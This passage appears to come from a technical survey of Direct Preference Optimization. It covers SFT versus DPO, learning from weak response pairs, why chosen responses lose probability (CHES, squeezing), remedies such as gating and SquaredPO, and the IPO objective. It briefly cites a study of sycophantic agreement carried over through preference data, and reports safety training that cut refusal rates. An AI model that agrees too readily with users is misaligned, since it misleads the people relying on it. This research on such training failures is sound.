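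The lower learning rate barely changed the SFT models but helped the models that DPO produced from them. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.8% to 6.3% after SFT and from 17.3% to 19.4% after DPO. Mistral's rose from 5.7% to 6.7% after SFT and from 15.6% to 21.5% after DPO. With SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model, Llama improved from 23.5% to 28.5%, but Mistral's score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. The baselines were checkpoints released by another team, so the learning rate may not have been the only difference. A lower rate could also help by reducing overfitting, so the results don't confirm the theory.

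Wang, Cheng and colleagues also tested two divergences that keep the reference model in the gradient. Let u be their reward, which is the log-ratio plus a value term. The Pearson χ² divergence gives the objective u − u²/4, so it weights a response by 1 − u/2. Squared Hellinger distance gives a weight of 1/(1 + u)². Both weights equal 1 at u = 0 and shrink as the response becomes more likely relative to the reference model, much as the DPO weight does. The SFT models were slightly worse than with ordinary cross-entropy at the lower learning rate, but Mistral's win rate after DPO rose from 21.5% to 23.1% with Pearson and 23.6% with Hellinger. Llama gained less than one point. A better SFT score therefore doesn't reliably predict which checkpoint DPO will improve most.

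An attempt to alternate the two methods shows how differently they behave in practice. The team split the SFT data and the preference data into four parts each and trained on them in turn. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Each SFT stage returned the model to about 5%, as expected, since the target of the SFT loss doesn't depend on the starting model. The team thinks the two objectives inherently conflict in this setting, but some of the conflict may come from the data, since SFT trained the model to imitate one set of responses while DPO moved it away from them. It is unclear why the last DPO stage failed.

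### Positive and negative learning during training

The positive part of DPO is weighted cross-entropy training. To measure how much the negative part adds, Wang, Wang and colleagues used their gradient scores for separate parts of the loss, a method they call endpoint probing. They first applied it to NPO, a loss that only lowers the probability of given responses. The scores stayed positive throughout training, so negative updates alone can move a model steadily towards particular alternatives.

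Whether DPO resembled supervised training depended on the prompts. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on UltraChat, trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback and collected the final model's responses to held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The full DPO update moved the model towards these responses at every checkpoint, and most of that movement came from positive learning. DPO therefore resembled supervised training on prompts like those in the training data.

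Negative learning also took over from positive learning on prompts from a separate dataset about helpfulness, though the full update still always pointed towards the final responses. In Qwen3-1.7B, this switch happened between steps 120 and 150. The result held when the team sampled tokens for the final responses instead of always taking the most likely one.

Off-policy data don't seem to cause this exchange, because the positive and negative parts also swapped roles at about the same point when the team ran online DPO on Qwen3-1.7B. In PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, positive learning always moved the model towards its final responses and negative learning always moved it away. The team suggests that this opposition keeps the policy exploring. For DPO, they suggest that late negative learning may help the model generalise to new kinds of prompts, but the scores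 measure only agreement with the final model, which may not be a good one.

Two ablations each removed either positive or negative learning while its score was negative, and both lowered the win rate. The first trained from the SFT checkpoint with positive learning alone, for up to 3,000 steps with Pythia and 120 with Qwen. The second continued from ordinary DPO checkpoints with negative learning alone, starting at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen.

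Their controlled DPO makes a rather different use of these phases. It changes the balance between the positive loss L⁺ and the negative loss L⁻ during training:

L = 2(1 − λ) L⁺ + 2λ L⁻

Setting λ = 1/2 gives ordinary DPO. The schedule selected for Qwen keeps λ at 0 until step 100, then raises it linearly to 1 at step 200. Training therefore starts as weighted cross-entropy on the chosen responses and ends by only lowering the probability of the rejected ones. On Qwen, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, and alternative schedules won 83.6% to 87.9%. On Llama 3 8B, DPO won 67.1% and the alternatives won 69.5% to 77.5%.

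These gains are hard to reconcile with the ablations, because controlled DPO removes the same parts in roughly the same phases. Perhaps a positive-only phase leaves the model worse at first but gives the later negative phase a better starting point. The ablations never combined the two phases. The win rates also aren't corrected for length, so longer responses may account for some of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that the equal weights on the two halves of a DPO update, which follow from the derivation, aren't the best choice for every stage of training.

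### Learning from pairs of weak responses

The effect of the negative part is clearest when the chosen responses are poor. In 2023, *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* paired responses from stronger and weaker models and found that DPO improved Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, significantly more than further SFT did. But its chosen responses came from strong models such as GPT-4. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether pairs could help even if the chosen response was no better than what the model could already write.

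They began by removing from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. In another test, the chosen responses were Llama 3.1 8B's own most likely outputs and the rejected ones came from its 3-billion-parameter sibling. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks:

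| Model | Chosen responses | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | weaker models' | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | weaker models' | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | its own | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

SFT lowered the average every time and DPO raised it, though only by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Reversing the pairs in the last test gave 63.2, so the order of the responses mattered, not just running DPO.

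A simpler experiment shows how imitating a response differs from following a preference's direction. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, while pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Cross-entropy training doesn't always reproduce the count in the data, since SFT on responses with nine headings produced 24.6. But only DPO moved the count away from both responses in the pair, and it moved it much too far.

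Geng and colleagues explain the effect with logistic regression, where a student with parameters θ predicts a label of 0 or 1 from an input x. If p is its predicted probability of 1, cross-entropy training on a teacher's label y_c pushes θ by (y_c − p)x. Subtracting the push towards a weaker teacher's label y_r leaves (y_c − y_r)x. The student's prediction cancels, just as the probabilities did for a single token. On average, the student moves along

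θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where θ_c and θ_r are the teachers' parameters. Since the better teacher is closer to the true parameters, this difference has a component in the right direction even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of it comes from the teachers' mistakes. In high dimensions these are nearly always unrelated to the student's own mistakes, so they do little damage at first. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the paper calculates that at least 90% of such teacher pairs help if there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

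The improvement in this example is tiny, however. With exact gradients and completely unrelated mistakes, the student reaches 80.2% accuracy at the best stopping point. Training indefinitely lowers this to 57%, because the teachers' mistakes eventually outweigh what the student had already learned. The loss in the proof has no weight like σ(−m) to slow training. The theorem therefore explains why weak pairs can help and why training must stop early, but not why they sometimes help a lot.

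Preference pairs from small models helped much more in a full post-training recipe. The SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. DPO on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, paired with responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. Even chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which itself averaged 45.8, raised the score to 59.3 when paired with responses from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues treated the larger model's response as the better one in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with this on 80.5% of the pairs, and using its labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

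Among all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. DPO on chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model also did better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. The starting checkpoint had already had SFT on strong responses, so more SFT may have had little to add. The model got worse when trained on the two datasets that paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the trained model's own, and both became less likely during training. The authors suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

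Later open models used the method at larger scale. In *Olmo 3* (2025), further SFT on the larger Qwen 3 model's reasoning traces made the trained model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. Reinforcement learning then produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. AMD reused these pairs for Instella-MoE. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* gives the same reason, that the contrast between the two traces in a pair can still be informative when imitating the stronger one no longer helps.

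A fixed pair of models also gives the policy an easy shortcut. It can learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of which response is better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single feature reveals. If the stronger model shows the feature with probability p_c and the weaker one with probability p_r, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

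1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the stronger model's response 75% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

Curci and colleagues rebuilt the preference dataset of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model several times, each time using responses from a single pair of models. The original data, which used many models and a judge, raised the average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In their wider set of training runs, the implicit reward ranked single-pair data correctly far more often than the judged data, but benchmark scores didn't improve to match. Length was one cue that could distinguish the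 responses, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias and still did badly. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting could rank a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

This evidence is consistent with one easily learned token reducing the weight on all the others, but Curci and colleagues didn't test the effect of the stylistic features directly by removing them. When they used nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, but didn't rise for Mistral 7B. The gain stayed well below that from judged data. A model's habits may also transfer along with its quality. *Sycophantic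 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns one such habit, agreeing too readily with the user, in training on pairs of this kind.

The two teams' results conflict most directly on OLMo 2. Geng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version, which averaged 55.0 with a single pair of Qwen models and 54.8 with the original judged data. The size of the trained model may explain part of the difference. Several of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, came from two models that were both much stronger than the one they trained, and Geng and colleagues also saw DPO fail under that condition. Curci and colleagues' Qwen 3 pair fits this explanation less well because its rejected responses came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

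## Why the chosen response can become less likely

The positive part of each DPO update raises the chosen response's log-probability, yet over a training run that log-probability often falls. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, which they define as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be as good as the chosen one or much worse.

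### A loss that fixes only a difference

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the log-ratio margin h. If training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 nats and the rejected one's by 15, the margin grows from 0 to 10, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had gained 5 nats and the rejected one had lost 5.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small and now old model, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats on average, and that of rejected responses by 26.4. For a 100-token response, a fall of 11.9 nats makes each token only about 11% less likely on average, but the whole response nearly 150,000 times less likely. But in LLaMA-7B, chosen responses lost only 0.06 nats on the same dataset and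 gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

Once the probability of a chosen response starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs on the TL;DR summaries. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

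Some reports use the term more loosely, to include a decline from a peak that stays above the starting point. In *ACPO* (2026), which concerns vision-language models, the chosen response's implicit reward rises early in DPO training and then declines to about +2, while the rejected response's reaches −25. Because the chosen response's reward is positive, that response is still more likely than under the reference model.

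Nothing in the loss prevents a fall. As the discussion of missing data explained, multiplying the probabilities of all covered responses by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and that factor can be less than one. Pipano and colleagues add that the same loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Let R be the highest reward of any response outside it. Probability can move to that response without a penalty, so at the optimum each response in the dataset has the log-ratio

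log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −1 − (R − r(x, y))/β

If the chosen and rejected rewards are 0.3 and 0.5 below R and β = 0.1, the log-ratios are −4 and −6. Their difference is 2, the same as at the RLHF optimum, but both responses have become much less likely than under the reference model. The loss has many other minimisers, so training needn't end at this one.

According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and co-authors made the stronger claim, in a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, that the chosen response must become less likely because the expected log-ratio is tied to a KL divergence. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If SFT has made the reference model reproduce the distribution of chosen responses, the average log-ratio of those responses therefore can't rise above zero.

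The conclusion doesn't hold if both responses come from the reference model and a judge then labels one chosen and the other rejected. In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, with pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model, the chosen responses have an average log-ratio of +0.23 at the optimum and the rejected ones −0.57.

### Shared parameters and the No/Never example

For a single token in a single context, the chosen token can't fall if training can adjust every logit independently. The DPO update then moves the logits along e_w − e_l. A token's log-probability changes by the change in its logit minus the average change under the current probabilities, which here is p_w − p_l. Per unit of step size, the chosen token's log-probability therefore changes by

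1 − p_w + p_l

This is always positive. The chosen response can become less likely only if there is another factor, such as parameters that several tokens share or contexts that differ between the two responses.

Real language models share parameters between tokens. The network turns the context into a vector called the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden state, so changing the hidden state changes many logits at once.

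Suppose that the unembeddings are fixed at No = (1, 0), Never = (1, 1) and Yes = (−1, −1), and that the current probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. DPO trains the model to prefer No to Never, so it moves the hidden state along the difference between their unembeddings, (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). This leaves the logit of No unchanged, lowers that of Never by 1 and raises that of Yes by 1. The average logit change is 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, and subtracting it gives the changes in log-probability:

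| Token | Probability | Change per unit, free logits | Change per unit, through the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Never | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Yes | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

The margin between No and Never grows in both cases. But when the update acts through the hidden state, training the model to prefer No makes Yes more likely. These rates apply to very small steps. After a full unit step, the probabilities are 0.41 for No, 0.03 for Never and 0.56 for Yes, so Yes has become the most likely answer.

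The chosen response becomes less likely because of the direction of the step. No and Never have the same first coordinate, which cancels in their difference, so the step follows the direction that separates Never from Yes. Misspecification isn't the cause, because for any set of positive probabilities for these three tokens, there is a two-dimensional hidden state that produces it.

The fall in No depends on keeping the unembeddings fixed. Training them too would add the free-logit update multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state. That squared length is about 4.8 for the hidden state that gives these probabilities, so the extra update would raise No by 2.4 per unit, far more than the fall of 0.2. In a transformer, though, many layers of parameters move the hidden state, and their combined effect can be much larger than that of the unembeddings. Experiments are needed to determine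 which effect is larger in practice.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition for any model and any length of response. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

In the example, the gradients with respect to the hidden state are (0.6, 0.2) for No and (0.6, 1.2) for Never. The squared length of the gradient for No is 0.40, and its inner product with the gradient for Never is 0.60. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.20 again. The chosen response's probability can fall only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Jian and colleagues tracked this difference between squared length and inner product while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It was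 positive at first and then became negative, while the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then fell.

### Experiments with single tokens

Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, long responses, conflicts between training examples or the initial SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt with one-token answers. The prompts came from the Persona dataset, in which the model says whether it agrees with a statement. They gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

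| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of No, but also forms of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of No, but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
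| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of Sure, but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Training shifted Llama 3's probability from "Yes" to "yes", which left the answer unchanged, but shifted OLMo's from "No" to "Yes", which reversed it. Reversals occurred when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings, as in the No/Never example. Results were similar for base models without the SFT stage, so SFT isn't necessary for the effect either.

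### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden state changes with every token. Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the hidden state after each sequence of tokens as a parameter that training can change directly. The chosen response's log-probability then depends on inner products between the hidden states of the two responses. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which comes from the model's predictions. These coefficients turned out to be mostly positive, so the team set them all to 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

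CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score is H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the summed hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. This is the condition of Jian and colleagues with the sign reversed and with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. For example, if H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If H_l is instead (1, −2), the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Computing the scores takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

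To test the score, the team used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, taken from points across the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, for every model they tried. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity didn't predict the falls: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the final hidden states.

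Response length also affects CHES. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a longer rejected response usually means a higher CHES. The experiment therefore shows that CHES is useful for prediction, but similarity in meaning may not be the only reason. Later data-filtering experiments used a version of CHES normalised for length.

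### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains the chosen response's fall in probability differently, through the negative part of the update. Ren and Danica Sutherland call this mechanism the squeezing effect. It requires only a softmax and an update that lowers the probability of an already unlikely token.

Lowering the probability of token l by gradient steps on the logits moves them along p − e_l. The logit of l falls by 1 − p_l, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The most likely token therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The next table shows one full unit step against the least likely token, D, and a separate step against the most likely one, A:

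| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

In the push against D, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. B and C still lose probability because the softmax's denominator, driven mostly by A, grows by a larger factor than their exponentiated logits do. D loses only 0.8 percentage points, but A gains 10.3, nearly all of them from B and C. For a small step against token l, another token gains only if its probability exceeds Σ p_j² − p_l, which is 0.53 here. In the push against A, this threshold is negative, so every alternative gains.

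Rejected responses from another model often contain tokens that the policy finds unlikely, so off-policy DPO resembles the push against D. If the chosen response isn't what the model would most likely have written, it is in the position of B or C. The measurements on Pythia-410M fit this account. The chosen and rejected responses became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85 and that of unrelated responses fell by 27.6 nats. Jian and colleagues saw something similar when they used DPO to train a model on sampled answers to 11 × 12. The model's most likely response became more likely even though they had left it out of the dataset, but in that run the chosen answers became more likely too.

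DPO pairs each negative push with a positive one, and in a shared context the two together always raise the chosen token. Ren reports that Razin and colleagues raised this objection and argued that a one-step analysis can't explain what happens over a whole training run. Ren replies that the pushes cancel only up to the first word that differs. After that, each negative push acts in a context with no matching positive push, and shared parameters carry its effect to other contexts.

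Ren tested this with a model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it, using fixed features. The positive and negative training sequences were random and equally long. Positive updates alone made the model's distributions flatter, but pairing them with negative updates concentrated probability on a few tokens. So the negative effects can accumulate even when each one has a positive counterpart. Random sequences are very different from text, though, and a more concentrated distribution doesn't by itself mean that the chosen sequence has become less likely.

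Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the effect over continued training in a three-class experiment. They first trained a classifier to predict class 0, then repeatedly updated it to make class 1 less likely. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and only class 0 gained. The experiment shows that squeezing can continue for many steps, but it had no positive updates, so it doesn't answer the objection about cancellation.

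Luo and colleagues attribute the growing difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label to the curvature of the loss. Under a negative update, this difference grows fastest in directions where the loss curves most strongly. To counteract the growth, they shift the output layer's weights slightly before computing each gradient. With this change, chosen responses became more likely in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the probability of rejected responses fell more slowly, and the most likely responses stopped gaining probability.

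Squeezing and similar hidden states may both contribute in one training run, but they differ in which response they predict will gain probability. Squeezing moves probability to the response that was already most likely. In the No/Never example, No was the most likely token, but probability moved to Yes because of the direction of Yes's unembedding.

### When the displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues found a harmful case in safety training. They tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge preferred refusals to compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then trained the models on these pairs with the DPO loss alone.

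Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As with No and Never, the chosen refusals became less likely and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. The models had generated the responses themselves, so on-policy data don't prevent displacement, even though pushing down a likely response should cause less squeezing.

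Displacement is probably harmless in much general training, where many different responses are acceptable and DPO often improves the model. It can even be desirable. In the delta learning experiments, some chosen responses were worse than what the model could already write, so training could succeed without making them more likely. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where changing a number in a solution usually makes it wrong, even though rewording it doesn't. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning, and points out that only a few responses to such problems are correct.

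A fall in the chosen log-probability is thus a reason to look at what the model now generates. The DPO loss and the margin improve whether the model now gives a better refusal or a harmful answer, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Changing the balance of the two pushes

Ordinary DPO always pushes towards the chosen response and against the rejected one with equal strength. Most remedies make the first push stronger relative to the second. In the No/Never example, if the two pushes have strengths a and b, the log-probability of No changes by 0.40a − 0.60b, so No becomes more likely only if a is more than 1.5 times b.

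DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty inside the logistic function. If s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the two responses, its loss is

−log σ(β [s_w − s_l − λ max(0, −s_w)])

The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once it falls below that level, the push to raise its probability becomes 1 + λ times as strong as the push to lower the rejected response's. This tends to keep the chosen response near its starting probability, but if λ is too small, the rejected response's gradient can still outweigh the stronger push and make the chosen response less likely.

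A simpler method adds cross-entropy on the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x)

The gradient of the cross-entropy term has the same coefficient α whatever the margin, and whether or not the chosen response has become less likely. As the DPO weight shrinks during training, the cross-entropy term makes up a growing share of the update.

Gradient gating weakens the negative push instead. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

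−log σ(β [s_w − g s_l]), with g = σ(50 (p̄ − 0.10))

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the rejected response's tokens. The gradient calculation treats the gate g as a constant. When p̄ is 0.30, the gate is almost 1 and the loss is close to ordinary DPO. When p̄ is 0.05, the gate is 0.08, so the loss pushes down an already unlikely rejected response much less, relative to its push on the chosen one. A second version of the gate uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and a threshold of 0.005, and never falls below 0.44. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* uses a factor with a similar purpose, which fades out updates on unlikely rejected responses.

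If w is the gradient weight under each loss, the condition for No to rise is:

| Loss | Push towards chosen | Push against rejected | No rises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | w | w | never |
| DPO-Positive, after the chosen response has fallen | (1 + λ)w | w | λ > 0.5 |
| DPO with added cross-entropy | w + α | w | α > w/2 |
| DPO with a gate | w | gw | g < 2/3 |

The gate also changes w, and this second effect can be the larger one. If s_w = 0, s_l = −30 and β = 0.1, ordinary DPO has a scaled margin of 3, so σ(−m) is 0.047 for both pushes. With g = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.3 and σ(−m) is 0.43. The push towards the chosen response is then nine times as strong, while the push against the rejected one is almost unchanged at 0.43 × 0.1 = 0.043. In such a case, gating works mainly by maintaining the push towards the chosen response, much as an added cross-entropy term does.

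### Results of the remedies

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. The table gives changes in log-probability from the SFT model:

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
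| Gate on the mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate on the 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The second method, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO so that pushing them down causes less squeezing. It didn't help the chosen responses here. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, which barely helped. Cal-DPO, which steers the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did almost as well as gating, even though it doesn't check the rejected response's probability. Gating made the chosen responses more likely for all four models on both datasets.

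It's less clear that gating produces better text. Judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons with the ungated versions, but the test used only 30 prompts, so the lower figures could easily be noise. The paper acknowledges that standard benchmarks and human judgements are still needed. Its comparison also leaves out DPO-Positive and added cross-entropy.

The refusal experiment compared cross-entropy with filtering more directly. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Most discarded pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, as the theory would predict. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding cross-entropy to DPO on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as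 keeping 5%, but with larger shares the refusal rate fell again. Filtering therefore worked best but discarded at least 85% of the data. A developer could get part of the benefit without computing CHES by using only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

An added cross-entropy term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, which is a drawback when those responses are weak. Its effect on displacement is also easy to misjudge without a control. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds little decline in the chosen log-probability under length-normalised DPO with such a term. But all of its runs include the term, so they can't show whether the log-probability would have declined more without it.

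Another option is to change the divergence in the original objective. For SquaredPO, Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on half the squared log-ratio. If s is a response's log-ratio, its implicit reward becomes β s e^(−s) instead of βs. At s = −2, the reward is −14.8β instead of −2β. A small fall in the chosen response's probability therefore greatly reduces the margin, while a small fall in the rejected response's probability greatly increases it, so the loss becomes small before either probability has moved far.

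SquaredPO reduced displacement considerably. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% became less likely in every later epoch. This made no clear difference to quality after one epoch, when the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. But after four epochs on TL;DR, the SquaredPO model's summaries won 51.0% of comparisons with the original model's, while the DPO model's won only 34.7%. The training settings were standard for DPO and weren't tuned for SquaredPO. Even so, SquaredPO's win rate never rose much above 50%, so the loss mainly protected the model from overtraining.

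## Other functions of the same margin

The DPO loss applies −log σ to the scaled margin m = βh. Any function that falls as h rises from zero would also train the policy to favour the chosen response, and researchers have tried many. The function determines what margin the policy ends with and how a pair's weight changes during training. The choice matters most for pairs on which judges almost always agree and for pairs with a wrong label.

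### Near-certain preferences

If judges prefer w to l with probability p, the expected DPO loss on the pair is lowest at

h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the ideal policy's odds as the reference model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, h rises from the earlier 13.9 for a preference of 80% to 46 for 99% and 69 for 99.9%. If p is exactly 1, h is infinite for any β, and the ideal policy never produces the rejected response. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty.

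They trace the problem to the log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as going from 50% to 91%, so the objective rewards both improvements equally.

This can happen even when true preferences are uncertain. If three judges each have an 80% chance of preferring w, all three choose w 51% of the time, and the observed preference is then 100%. In a dataset with one judgement per pair, the observed preference is 100% for every pair.

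RLHF's reward model has no finite optimum for such pairs either, but Azar and colleagues explain that in practice regularisation keeps the fitted difference in reward finite, so the model underfits them. If that difference is 3, the optimal RLHF policy has h = 3/β, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so β still controls the distance from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can also restrain it. They offer no experiment measuring how much protection underfitting gives.

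*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings back the separate reward model but not reinforcement learning. It fits an explicit reward, then trains the policy with a squared-error loss so that differences in implicit reward match differences in explicit reward. Because the explicit reward is finite, the policy's target is finite too. That target is only as good as the reward model, so the method also has a pessimistic version for uncertain rewards.

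### From ΨPO to IPO

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that uses preference probabilities directly. Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data, and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function. For a single prompt, the ΨPO objective is

max_π E_{y∼π, y′∼μ} [Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

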